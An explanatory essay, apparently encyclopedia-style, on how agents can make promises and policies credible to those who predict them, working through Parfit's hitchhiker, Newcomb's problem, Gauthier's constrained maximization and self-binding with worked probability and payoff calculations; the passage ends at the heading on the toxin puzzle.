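# How agents can make their dispositions credible to those who predict them

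## The problem of being predicted, and what a predictor can read

In decision theory and game theory, a promise, threat or policy is credible when those who must respond to it beforehand believe it enough to act on it. Credibility is hard to achieve when the agent who made the promise would gain by breaking it later. Such an agent needs a disposition, which is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, and it needs a predictor to believe in that disposition. A predictor is anyone or anything that forecasts the agent's later act and treats the agent accordingly beforehand. One familiar remedy is external binding, in which the agent signs a contract or hands over a deposit so that keeping the promise is in its interest. The problem is harder without binding, when the agent has only its character, its reasoning and its word. These cases also interest philosophers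 of intention, because it is unclear whether someone can sincerely intend to do something she will have no reason to do when the time comes.

### The hitchhiker and the driver's threshold

The standard example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver is a stranger, and Parfit offers him a great reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. Parfit assumes that he cannot lie convincingly, since a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also assumes that he is "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would break the promise. Because he cannot hide this, the stranger knows it too, and Parfit spends the night in the desert. The stranger would have driven him home if he had been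 disposed to keep promises even when doing so was worse for him.

A later version has higher stakes because the traveler will die if the driver leaves her. LessWrong's *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a wiki entry on a web forum about rationality, quotes it from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The driver is as selfish as the traveler and an expert at reading facial expressions. He asks whether she will give him $100 from a cash machine in town. She says yes, but paying will no longer benefit her once she is there. The driver sees that she is lying and leaves.

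How sure does the driver have to be? Let *p* be the probability he gives to payment and *c* what the trip costs him in fuel and time. Stopping brings him *p* × $100 on average, so a driver who cares only about money stops when

*p* × 100 > *c*, that is, when *p* > *c*/100.

If the trip costs the driver $60 and the traveler offers $100, he stops when he thinks the probability that she will pay is above 0.6, the credibility threshold. He does not need certainty, and his calculation leaves out the value of her life, however much it matters in hers. Offering more money lowers the threshold, to 0.3 for an offer of $200. A larger offer does not help Parfit's narrator, who will not pay any amount and whose face shows it.

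### What a sign is worth

Most drivers cannot read a face so well. They see signs that go with reliability to some degree, and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the worth of each. Suppose that half of all travelers are reliable, meaning that they would pay in town. Suppose also that 90% of the reliable ones show some sign, perhaps a steady voice as they promise, and that 40% of the others show it too. Out of 100 travelers, 45 reliable and 20 unreliable ones have the steady voice. The probability that a traveler with the sign will pay is therefore

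(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.45 / 0.65 ≈ 0.69.

This is above 0.6, so the driver stops. If reliable and unreliable travelers showed the sign equally often, the probability would stay at 0.5 and he would drive on.

A sign's value to a predictor depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often genuine agents show the sign than performers do (performers are agents who put on the outward signs of a disposition while planning to act otherwise). In the example, the ratio is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the sign. If half the travelers are reliable, the odds rise from 1 to 2.25, which is a probability of 0.69. The driver's threshold of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5, so any sign with a ratio above 1.5 is enough. This lets him tolerate a fair amount of imitation. If more of the unreliable travelers learn to steady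 their voices, he keeps stopping until 60% of them can do it, and then he stops for nobody. The sign must be stronger when reliable travelers are scarcer. If only one in five is reliable, the odds start at 0.25 and the ratio must be above 6.

Many signs of character come in degrees, and the economist Robert Frank built a model on this fact in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987). The article starts from the observation that a blush can expose a lie, yet people known to blush have an advantage wherever others must trust them. *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか* (鵜野, 2021), a Japanese review of Frank's article, works through the model with numbers. Each person gives off a signal that depends partly on character and partly on noise. Honest people average 3 on the scale and dishonest people average 2, with the same spread around each average. A reading of 2.5 is equally common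 in both groups, so an observer learns nothing from it. A reading of 3 is about 1.8 times as common among the honest, so it raises an observer's probability that the person is honest from 0.3 to 0.44, or from 0.7 to 0.81. The observer becomes certain that the person is honest only when the reading is above 4, because no dishonest person in the model can reach that level.

### Newcomb's problem

The hitchhiker story involves a promise and a rescue, and readers' moral feelings about these may affect their judgment. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, involves neither. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with a good record has already examined her and put the million in the opaque box only if he expected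 her to take that box alone.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory ranks each act by its expected payoff, given that the agent performs it. If the predictor is right with probability *R*, taking one box is worth *R* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 + (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000. At 90% accuracy, these values are $900,000 and $101,000. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives the break-even accuracy as 0.5005, so an evidential agent takes one box even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Neal also requires that, given her choice, nothing else the agent knows about herself changes her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. Most statements of the problem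 omit this condition, but without it she could not apply the general accuracy figure to her own case.

Causal decision theory ranks each act by what it would cause and ignores what it would merely indicate. The predictor has left, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. If she gives probability *q* to the million being there, taking only that box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. She therefore takes both, however accurate the predictor is. Yet *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) points out that the same agent would have chosen to bind herself to one box before the prediction, because doing so would have caused the predictor to put the million in it.

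Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem, but both lead the traveler to keep her money at the cash machine. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the desert case, the fee is $1,000, the traveler values her life at $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in town, a causal agent sees that she gains nothing more by paying. An evidential agent already knows that she got the ride, so learning that she had paid would only be bad news. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves both behind. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the agent sees the million before choosing. In that case too, someone has already provided the large benefit because of a prediction, and both theories lead the agent to keep the small sum.

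Under their own proposal, functional decision theory, the agent chooses as though she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever it is computed, including in the predictor's model of her. Such an agent takes one box and pays the driver. Causal decision theorists have long answered that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, and that a rational agent who ends up poorer has made no mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what people will do, and anyone is free to predictably take one box. Neal defends taking both boxes in every version of the problem that could be carried out in practice.

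Part of this dispute turns on a quantity that can in principle be measured. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, asks what would happen if someone gave a whole population one decision theory, through schooling for instance, before the predictor examined anyone. Let Δ be the amount by which the chance of a "both boxes" forecast rises when people follow the causal theory instead of the evidential one. Causal agents always collect the small prize *x*, and they lose the large prize *z* with an extra probability of Δ. They do better on average only if

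Δ < *x*/*z*,

which for Newcomb's amounts means a Δ below 0.001. If the predictor works from age, sex and education alone, Δ could be zero and the causal agents come out ahead. If he picks up something that changes with the way people decide, they almost certainly do not. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still take both boxes once the predictor has gone, since Sjölander's measure compares ways of deciding that were in place before the forecast. For an agent who can still shape her disposition, though, Δ is the number to know. It depends on what the predictor reads.

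### When each side predicts the other

In the desert one party predicts and the other acts. Often both do both, and the usual model of that is the prisoner's dilemma. Milinski (2026), in *Economic Games*, describes it as a game in which two players decide at the same moment whether to cooperate. They gain most jointly if both cooperate, but a lone defector gains most of all and leaves the cooperator with least. With simple numbers, the row player's payoff coming first:

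| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

Defecting pays 2 more whatever the other player does, so two players who both defect for that reason get 2 each when they could have had 4. In Frank's model, people who want to cooperate can also turn down the risky venture for a safe one that pays 2 and requires no trust. An honest person who thinks her partner will cooperate with probability *p* expects 4*p* from the risky venture, so she should enter it when *p* is above 0.5. This is the driver's calculation with different stakes. If half the population were honest, hearing the steady voice would be enough for her to enter. If only 30% were, it would raise her estimate to 0.49, just below the threshold, and she would decline. The philosopher David Gauthier used the term "constrained maximizer" for a similar agent, one that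 cooperates with those it expects to cooperate even when defecting would pay more.

### Five kinds of predictor

The simplest kind of predictor considers only incentives and expects the agent to do whatever will benefit it most when the time comes. LessWrong's *Pre-Commitment* describes a common view in game theory that an agent is committed if the penalty for backing out exceeds the gain. The agent's policy and sincere reasoning don't change this predictor's expectations, and a declaration does so only if making it public raises the penalty for backing out enough. 鵜野 retells the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a kidnapper who loses his nerve and would like to free his victim. She promises not to go to the police, but both know she will have no incentive to keep the promise once she is free, so he cannot let her go. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to a crime of her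 own, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that he could blackmail her afterwards. This is external binding, which does not depend on her character.

Other predictors sort people by past record and traits, then forecast that each person will do what their group has mostly done. Neal argues that such a predictor could run a genuine Newcomb problem today, given money and a willingness to bend ethical rules, though without near-perfect accuracy. To show how crude the method can be, he retells a story from other philosophers in which a game-show oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and because nearly all such students take both boxes, the oracle leaves the opaque box empty. Nothing the contestant thinks on stage could have changed that. The oracle's 99% accuracy with philosophy students also doesn't guarantee that it can predict an unusual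 one, such as a former military intelligence officer. A standing policy affects this kind of forecast slowly, as the agent builds a visible history of kept promises. A policy adopted this morning doesn't affect it at all, and private reasoning can't. A declaration counts only if the predictor has data on how people who made similar ones went on to behave.

Parfit's stranger and Yudkowsky's driver read face and speech. A declaration matters to them even if the words are easy to say, because making it gives the predictor something to watch. Sincere reasoning can also affect the prediction, to the extent that a sincere intention looks different from a feigned one. How different they look is an empirical question, which the thought experiments settle by stipulation. If 99% accuracy means that the driver misjudges one sincere traveler in a hundred and one liar in a hundred, his reading has a likelihood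 ratio of 99, and he could safely stop for a traveler who seemed truthful even if only 2% of travelers were reliable. The game theorist Ken Binmore (2006) dismisses the idea that people can reliably signal their dispositions by involuntary expressions, and complains that it keeps coming back after its critics thought they had disposed of it. Even a driver who could detect every lie would read only the traveler's state of mind in the desert, so a traveler who sincerely meant to pay but changed her mind at the cash machine would pass his test. Parfit excludes this case by assuming that his narrator knows himself.

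A predictor who simulates the agent's thinking would not have that blind spot, since the simulation could run past the promise to the moment in town. For him, a policy or sincere reasoning counts if it would survive the temptation, and a declaration matters only through its effect on the agent's later thinking. If an agent planned to fake the disposition and then defect, the simulation would include her planning. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a predictor to a second calculator on the other side of the globe, which may differ in design from the first but gives the same answer to the same sum if both work. They allow the simulation to be as rough as a mental model or notes on scratch paper. Neal thinks that only detailed simulation could give nearly perfect prediction, and that it is beyond present technology and perhaps any technology. It would also change the decision problem, because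 if a simulated mind is conscious in the way a real one is, an agent looking at the boxes cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so Neal concludes that even a causal decision theorist should take one box.

The last kind of predictor reads the agent's program. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), the predictor takes the agent's decision function as an input to his own, so he need not decide the way the agent does. A predictor can do this with software by reading its code. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) includes a Newcomb problem in which a predictor of accuracy α reads the agent's policy directly. If the policy takes one box with probability *p*, he forecasts one box with probability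 *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Going from never to always taking one box shifts that probability by 2α − 1. In the experiment, one-boxing was the better policy once α passed 0.55, the threshold Sjölander's inequality gives when the small prize is a tenth of the large one. This predictor can see any policy written into the program and check a declaration against the code. He can also take the agent's reasoning into account if he can work out what the program will conclude. Two agents that read programs can condition their cooperation on each other's code.

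### Having the disposition, acting on it and showing it

People arguing about these cases often confuse three questions: whether an agent benefits from having the disposition, whether it is rational to act on it when the time comes, and whether others can tell that the agent has it.

Whether a traveler benefits from being reliable depends mostly on what happens before payment is due. When the driver stops for everyone with a steady voice, reliable travelers get a ride 90% of the time and pay $100 for it, while the others get one 40% of the time and pay nothing. If the ride is worth *L* dollars, being reliable is better when 0.9 × (*L* − 100) > 0.4 × *L*, or *L* > $180. Anyone dying of thirst would value a ride at more than that. If a steady voice were equally common in both kinds of traveler (a likelihood ratio of 1), the driver would treat them alike and reliability would bring no reward.

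Parfit examines a theory on which each person's one supreme aim is that his own life go as well as possible. Under this theory, it would be rational for the stranded man to make himself trustworthy, but still irrational for him to hand over the money once he is home. Parfit finds no contradiction in this. Yudkowsky and Soares object that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act beforehand, it is rational to behave predictably as though one had. They also argue that a theory is a poor candidate for the true one if it implies that its followers should stop using it. Some causal decision theorists accept the inconsistency over time and see nothing wrong with it. They all agree that being trustworthy gets the man home, but they disagree about whether "rational" applies to a single act or to a whole way of deciding.

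It may seem that Parfit's narrator could escape all this by simply deciding, in the desert, to keep his word. Parfit considers the suggestion and rejects it. A man who knows that he never does what is worse for him knows that he will not pay, and he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. If he *can* decide it, he must already believe that he is no longer that kind of man. (The toxin puzzle, in which a prize goes to anyone who sincerely intends to drink an unpleasant potion the next day, isolates the same obstacle.)

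Whether others can recognize a commitment is a separate question. According to LessWrong, a commitment wins the million if the predictor can read it, and binds the agent if she follows through. Either condition can hold without the other. Of every 100 travelers who meet the driver in the example, he leaves 5 in the desert who would have paid but lack the steady voice, and takes 20 into town who never pay him the $100.

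## Adopting a standing policy

A standing policy is a rule for a class of situations, adopted before any of them arises. For example, a traveler might have a policy of paying anyone who rescues her in return for a promise of later payment. If she already lives by it when her car breaks down, the driver who finds her may have evidence that she will pay. Someone who wants such a policy has to decide when to adopt it and what it should require. She also needs something to keep her to it when she would gain by breaking it.

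### The deadline

Neal stages Newcomb's problem in two rooms. Each participant first waits in an examination room, where the predictor may measure whatever he likes as long as he does not alter her thinking in any unusual way. After he fills the boxes, she moves to a deliberation room with paper, pencil and ample time. Neal insists that she have this time because her thoughts in the examination room might affect what the predictor puts in the opaque box. A policy that she brings into the examination room can therefore be one of the causes of the forecast, but a policy that she adopts in the deliberation room comes too late to affect it.

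According to Neal, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn holds that the participant makes her choice before the forecast, even if she has never heard of the problem, because her later thinking only reveals a view she already held. Neal replies that people can reconsider a view and come to quite a different one.

Adopting a policy in time helps only if the predictor detects it. Neal's feasible predictor sorts people into categories, such as people born in North America who have taken no philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. Of these traits, a participant could easily have changed only whether they had taken a philosophy course. To learn how people in each category choose, the predictor would first have to run trials on people he had deceived about his accuracy.

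In one of Neal's examples there are two groups. The larger has 80% of the population, and 5% of its members take one box. In the smaller group 55% do. The predictor forecasts one box for everyone in the smaller group and for 13.9% of the larger, whom he picks at random. He is then right about 77% of the people who take one box and 77% of those who take both. An evidential agent takes one box at anything above the 0.5005 mentioned earlier, which is the accuracy *R* at which *R* × 1,000,000 equals 1,000 + (1 − *R*) × 1,000,000. But Newcomb's amounts give these average winnings in the example:

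| | Takes one box | Takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Larger group | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Everyone | about $770,000 | about $231,000 |

Within each group, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. People who take one box are richer overall because 73% of them belong to the smaller group, compared with 11% of those who take both. Resolving to take one box would not move a participant into the smaller group, even if she did so in the examination room.

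Neal argues for taking both boxes against a statistical predictor by comparing the problem with an imaginary lesion that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Someone with that desire gains nothing by abstaining, because abstaining does not remove the lesion. A participant who knew her group and the predictor's rule would learn nothing more about the box from her choice, so the case would no longer be a Newcomb problem. Neal's participants lack this knowledge, but he argues that if taking both boxes is better under every causal explanation that might link a participant's choice to the forecast, it is also better when she does not know which explanation is true.

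Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends evidential decision theory, rejects that last step. The participant's choice is a sign of what the box contains only until she learns her group, so Ahmed sees nothing wrong with her choosing differently before and after. Neal replies with a case in which, by rare luck, she can pay $500 after the boxes are filled to learn which cause is at work in her. An evidential agent apparently should pay, and then take both boxes whatever she learns. Neal thinks she should save the money and take both boxes right away.

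Neal also describes an impersonal version, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone based on what most of the population would do. Either everyone finds the million or nobody does, so those who take both boxes always leave $1,000 richer than those who take one. A single resident of Toronto cannot change the forecast by adopting a policy, but if most of the city adopted one-boxing before the predictor drew his sample, everyone's box would be full.

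An experiment from 1992, discussed by Neal, offers a little evidence that statistical prediction of this kind could work. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. No such program existed, and the stakes were about a dollar. Afterwards, the experimenters found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of those who took one box and 71% of those who took both. These figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, since the experimenters picked it using the same 40 people.

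A policy adopted late can still count if the predictor simulates the participant's deliberation. Even a policy that first occurs to her in the second room may already have shaped the forecast. Neal advises her to take one box here because she may be the simulated participant, but if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, she may do best to choose at random.

### Gauthier's condition

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argues for constrained maximization, the policy of cooperating with those one expects to cooperate. Straightforward maximizers do whatever benefits them most at the time, which in a prisoner's dilemma means defecting. Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, meaning others can read their dispositions better than by chance but not with certainty.

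Whether the policy pays depends on three quantities. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for one of her own kind and gets exploited. With the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma (4 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, 6 for an exploiter and 0 for the victim), the averages are:

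| Partner | To a constrained maximizer | To a straightforward maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained (chance *r*) | 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* | 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 4*q* |
| Straightforward (chance 1 − *r*) | 0*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − 2*q* | 2 |

Weighting the rows by how often each kind of partner turns up gives 2 + 2*rp* − 2(1 − *r*)*q* for the constrained maximizer and 2 + 4*rq* for the straightforward one. The first is larger when *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, that is, when

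*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population is constrained, *p* must be more than 3 times *q*. If only a tenth is, *p* must be more than 11 times *q*. For example, if constrained maximizers recognize each other 66% of the time, the share of their meetings with straightforward maximizers in which they are exploited must be below 22% in the first case and 6% in the second. Even if nearly everyone is constrained, *p* must still be more than twice *q*, because exploiting a cooperator gains 4 over mutual defection and cooperating with one gains only 2.

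Other payoffs change the condition. If *e* is the payoff for exploiting, *m* for mutual cooperation, *n* for mutual defection and *s* for being the victim, the same steps lead to

*p*/*q* > (*e* − *n*)/(*m* − *n*) + ((1 − *r*)/*r*) × (*n* − *s*)/(*m* − *n*).

When cooperation is worth a lot (a large *m* − *n*), both terms are smaller, so people can tolerate more mistakes about each other.

The steady voice from the driver's example does poorly by this standard. About 90% of reliable people have it, but so do 40% of the others. Two constrained maximizers who judge by voice recognize each other when both have it, so *p* is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, while *q* is 0.4. The ratio *p*/*q* is about 2.03, so constraint is worthwhile only if about 98% of the population is already constrained. The same sign was good enough for the traveler because she valued the ride so much more than the fare.

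### Accidents, and other people who choose

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, amends Gauthier's model to allow for accidental exploitation, then argues that the model still does not prove what Gauthier wanted. In the steady-voice example, two constrained maximizers may meet when only one of them has the voice. The one without it hears it in her partner and cooperates, while her partner does not hear it and defects. This happens in 18% of their meetings. The calculation above treated these meetings as mutual defection, worth 2 to each, but one gets 6 and the other 0, an average of 3. Correcting this lowers the share of constrained maximizers the policy needs from 98% to 80%. Accidental exploitation would instead hurt the policy in a game where exploiter and victim got less in total than two defectors would.

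Franssen mainly criticizes the derivation for treating *r* as a given number. Gauthier does this deliberately. In a passage that Sobel quotes in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Gauthier has the agent choose her best disposition while "taking others' dispositions as fixed". Sobel asks what happens if an agent thinks that other people's dispositions are not fixed independently of hers. Franssen argues that Gauthier's reasoning fits only the special case of a lone chooser who enters a population of people who follow rules without choosing them.

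Suppose instead that two people each choose a policy before they meet. If the other chooses constraint, constraint yields 2 + 2*p* and straightforward maximization yields 2 + 4*q*, so constraint is better when *p* is more than twice *q*. If the other chooses straightforward maximization, constraint yields 2 − 2*q* and straightforward maximization yields 2, so constraint is worse whenever there is any risk of exploitation. Each is therefore right to choose constraint only if she thinks the probability that the other will, now called *r*, is high enough. With *p* at 0.66 and *q* at 0.22, *r* has to be above one half. The payoffs alone give neither a reason to think that it is, since two straightforward maximizers would also have no reason to switch. Franssen concludes that both would choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

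Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, answers other critics of Gauthier, but some of his points apply here. He observes that people can choose a policy when they are not dealing with anyone. A newcomer to a settled society can treat the habits she finds there as facts, much as Gauthier's method requires. This does not help Franssen's two choosers, who have no settled habits to observe. Dean also concedes that straightforward maximization could become the right policy if everyone became much less translucent. Even where constraint brings more over a lifetime, he does not think every agent would choose it, because some people's present preferences do not include doing well over a lifetime.

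The policy thus best suits someone whose character others can see, who reads others well and who can choose whom she deals with, since dealing mostly with constrained maximizers raises *r* for her. When few of the people she deals with are constrained maximizers, Gauthier's rule limits her losses, because it requires her to cooperate only where she expects cooperation in return. Otherwise she is to "behave as a straightforward maximizer", a phrase Sobel quotes from Gauthier.

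### Binding from outside and from within

An agent who has chosen a policy still has to keep it. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) describes a modern Ulysses walking home to his wife and dinner. His route passes a bar called the Sirens, where his friends are drinking. He would rather go home, but he expects to change his mind when they call to him. The social theorist Jon Elster recommends that people in this position remove the later option in advance if that is easier than resisting it, so Ulysses should take another street.

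Other forms of external binding leave the option open but attach a penalty to it. Schelling's kidnap victim could still go to the police after confessing to her captor, but he could then reveal what she had confessed. Similarly, a traveler could give the driver a watch to hold until she paid. If the watch was worth more than $100 to her and she trusted him to return it, even a perfectly selfish traveler would pay, and the driver would have to judge only the watch. The method fails if she has nothing to hand over or if the predictor cannot see the arrangement before he decides. Verbeek adds that closing off options reduces freedom, and some people reject the method for that reason.

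His main complaint about Elster is that Ulysses's decision to go home does no work, since the other street does all of it. Scott Shapiro, a philosopher whom Verbeek discusses, holds that a genuine decision is itself a commitment device, because it removes the option of entering the bar. A predictor could then treat a genuine decision as proof of the later act. Verbeek thinks this is too good to be true. It would cure weakness of will at a stroke, and nobody could ever make a genuine decision and then fail to carry it out. He prefers an account that he takes from Michael Bratman, on which people settle plans in advance because they have limited time and make mistakes under pressure. A plan to go home makes the bar inadmissible for Ulysses, but he can still walk in. Anyone forecasting his evening would therefore also want to know how firmly he keeps to his plans. (Whether keeping to them is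 rational when the moment comes is a separate dispute.)

In 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne considered agents with a stronger inner power, the ability to bind themselves irrevocably to a future course of action. In one of their cases, which involves no predictor, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one after another within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Taking any single piece leaves her better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself to stop after the first hundred, she would get nearly the whole apple and avoid the loss. The three philosophers conclude that this power would be very useful, but that Eve is not irrational for lacking it.

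Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) objects to the general principle behind this verdict, that a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it happens only to agents who cannot bind themselves. He argues that saying Eve would have been fine if she could bind herself amounts to saying that she would have been fine in a different situation. This reply would excuse the theory if no theory let her avoid the bad result without binding herself, but some do.

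Schwarz is more sympathetic in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. He is inclined to agree that an ideally rational agent needs the power to bind herself, but he describes using it as turning one's future self into an automaton. Someone who has bound herself to take one box will take it, but at that point she is executing a plan rather than making a decision. The difference doesn't matter to a predictor, who forecasts only what she will do.

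Self-binding can also come too late to influence the prediction. Meacham imagines a Newcomb predictor who makes his forecast before the agent is born. An agent who follows causal decision theory cannot influence that forecast, even with perfect power over her future self. She therefore sees no reason to bind herself to taking one box, so she takes both and gets $1,000.

### Choosing the policy itself

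Several theories dispense with the separate act of binding. Meacham sketches one, which he calls committal decision theory. The agent considers complete strategies, each of which gives an act for every decision she might face, and scores them by the beliefs and desires she started with:

value of a strategy = Σ (initial probability of outcome *w*, given the strategy) × (initial value of *w*).

She then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. This is what she would have bound herself to do if she could, but she need not have made any plan or commitment beforehand. She can still use information she has gained since, because a strategy can prescribe different acts depending on what she knows.

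Functional decision theory, described earlier, has a similar effect. Under updateless decision theory, an agent does what she would have wanted to commit to before learning her present circumstances. An agent who follows such a theory needs no outside constraint or special willpower to follow through. The traveler pays because paying is part of the best policy, and a driver who knows that she reasons this way can expect her to pay.

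Critics point to cases where the policy requires something terrible. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, an essay defending such policies, gives a slightly altered version of a case devised by the philosopher William MacAskill. The last person in the universe faces two transparent boxes and must take one. Taking the right-hand box will cover her living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning to death. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there only if he expected her to take the right-hand box on seeing it. Someone with a policy of always taking the left-hand box will almost certainly find it empty and have nothing to clean. Judged in advance, that policy may look better than one that guarantees hours of cleaning. An agent who follows functional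 decision theory therefore takes the left-hand box even when she sees the bomb in it. Schwarz, who refereed the paper on functional decision theory, called this recommendation insane.

The essay proposes that we stop treating such verdicts as claims about which act is rational. It would leave that question to ordinary decision theory and assign the policies to a separate subject, "commitment theory", which studies what it would have been good to commit to. A person adopts these policies by making one "great commitment", to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The argument for making it starts with blackmail. A predictor threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless he gets $100, but he loses something by making the threat, and he makes it only to people he expects to pay. Everyone agrees that it is better to be committed in advance to not paying. The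 great commitment extends this to all such cases, and no one has to claim that she can change the past. The essay maintains that its practical advice is the same as functional decision theory's, including the advice about the bomb. It leaves open the empirical question of whether a person could keep to the policy with her life at stake.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, distinguishes two cases that this extension treats alike. A causal agent has good reason to commit herself where the commitment will affect how others predict her, but it doesn't follow that she should act the same way where it can have no such effect. In the discussion under his article, he uses the example of counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. On heads, he pays the agent $10,000 if he has predicted that she would hand over $100 on tails, and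 on tails he asks for the $100. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, and a causal agent would make it if the predictor could take it into account. DiGiovanni's agent never had that chance and first faces the request after tails, when paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing.

A reader answered that she could have made a broad commitment long ago to pay in all situations of this kind. That would cover only forecasts made after the commitment, so it would miss the one Meacham's predictor made before her birth. The commitment-theory essay acknowledges this gap but considers it negligible for humans, because nobody has been modeling their earlier selves closely enough for it to matter. If that is right, the two sides differ in practice only over forecasts that are very old and very detailed. On either view, a traveler who expects to meet drivers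 who read faces has the same reason to adopt a policy of paying.

Schwarz objects even to commitments made early enough if the agent doesn't know what she will face when she makes them. In his counterpart to Newcomb's problem, Newcomb's Revenge, a demon examines how the agent would choose in the original problem and puts the million in the opaque box only if she would take both boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge. People with a one-box policy for the original get $1,000, and the others get $1,001,000. With perfect predictors, a one-box policy therefore gains $999,000 in the original problem and loses $1,000,000 in the Revenge. It raises the agent's expected winnings only if the original is at least slightly more likely to come up, which Schwarz sees no reason to assume.

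A reader of Schwarz's blog replied that people decide every day whether to trust someone by judging their character, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. This seems right for promises and rescues, and it favors adopting the policy early. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and the welfare of others, so fewer everyday cases may be like Newcomb's problem than it seems when payoffs are counted only in dollars.

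### How policies fail

A policy may be too vague for others to predict what the agent will do. Suppose the driver is certain that a traveler keeps all fair bargains, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that she would consider $100 a fair price for saving her life. His probability that she will pay is 0.5, below his threshold of 0.6, so he leaves her there even if she would have paid. He would have taken her home if her policy had been "I pay the agreed price to anyone who rescues me." The great commitment is also vague, because its advocates have yet to work out what it covers. Meacham's theory has several versions, which can prescribe different acts depending on whether the agent's initial beliefs are her first actual ones or those she should have had without any evidence. When a policy is vague, people who know it and trust the agent to follow it still disagree about what she will do.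 She can check for this beforehand by asking friends to predict what she would do in a few test cases.

Other policies are too rigid. Verbeek describes Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls revolting but has noticed that older boys start to like them. Mark could resolve now to avoid girls for life, but Verbeek advises against it because what is good for him may really change. Ulysses, by contrast, has reason to distrust the judgment he will have outside the bar. A policy can also be too rigid because it relies on the agent never slipping. Meacham admits that, under his committal theory, an alcoholic should go to a bar whose atmosphere she enjoys, because going and not drinking is the best strategy, even though she expects to drink once she is there. Signs of rigidity are that the agent keeps following the rule when it hurts her and no longer brings any benefit, or that she drops it altogether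 the first time it hurts.

An exception for changed circumstances makes a policy less rigid, but if the exception is loose, the policy becomes vague again, and the driver has to wonder whether arriving safely in town will count as a change. On Verbeek's account, a plan resists reconsideration until new information turns up. This suggests limiting the exception to facts the traveler could not have foreseen, such as the driver having sabotaged her car. The driver can then still predict what she will do in ordinary cases. Her safe arrival would not qualify, because she knew in the desert that she would one day be standing at a cash machine with no further need of the driver. Dean makes a similar point about policies in general. If a policy is best for a certain situation, he thinks it perverse to say that it becomes wrong merely because the situation has arisen.

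A policy adopted too late changes the agent's behavior without changing how the predictor treats her. DiGiovanni discusses a job candidate who will make a better impression if she is bold. If she resolves beforehand to be bold, she arrives confident and the interviewer responds to that, but if she arrives shy and starts acting boldly halfway through, she cannot undo the impression she has already made. Similarly, if a traveler resolves at the cash machine to pay all her rescuers from now on, that resolution did not get her the ride there. It may help her with the next driver if it shows in her face or her record by then.

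## Reasoning it through until the intention is sincere

A traveler can adopt a clear policy of paying her rescuers, even years before she needs it, and still not believe she will keep it. A driver who can read faces will then see that she is only reciting the policy. To convince him, she has to think the matter through until she really expects to pay. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can do that when she will gain nothing by paying.

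### The toxin puzzle

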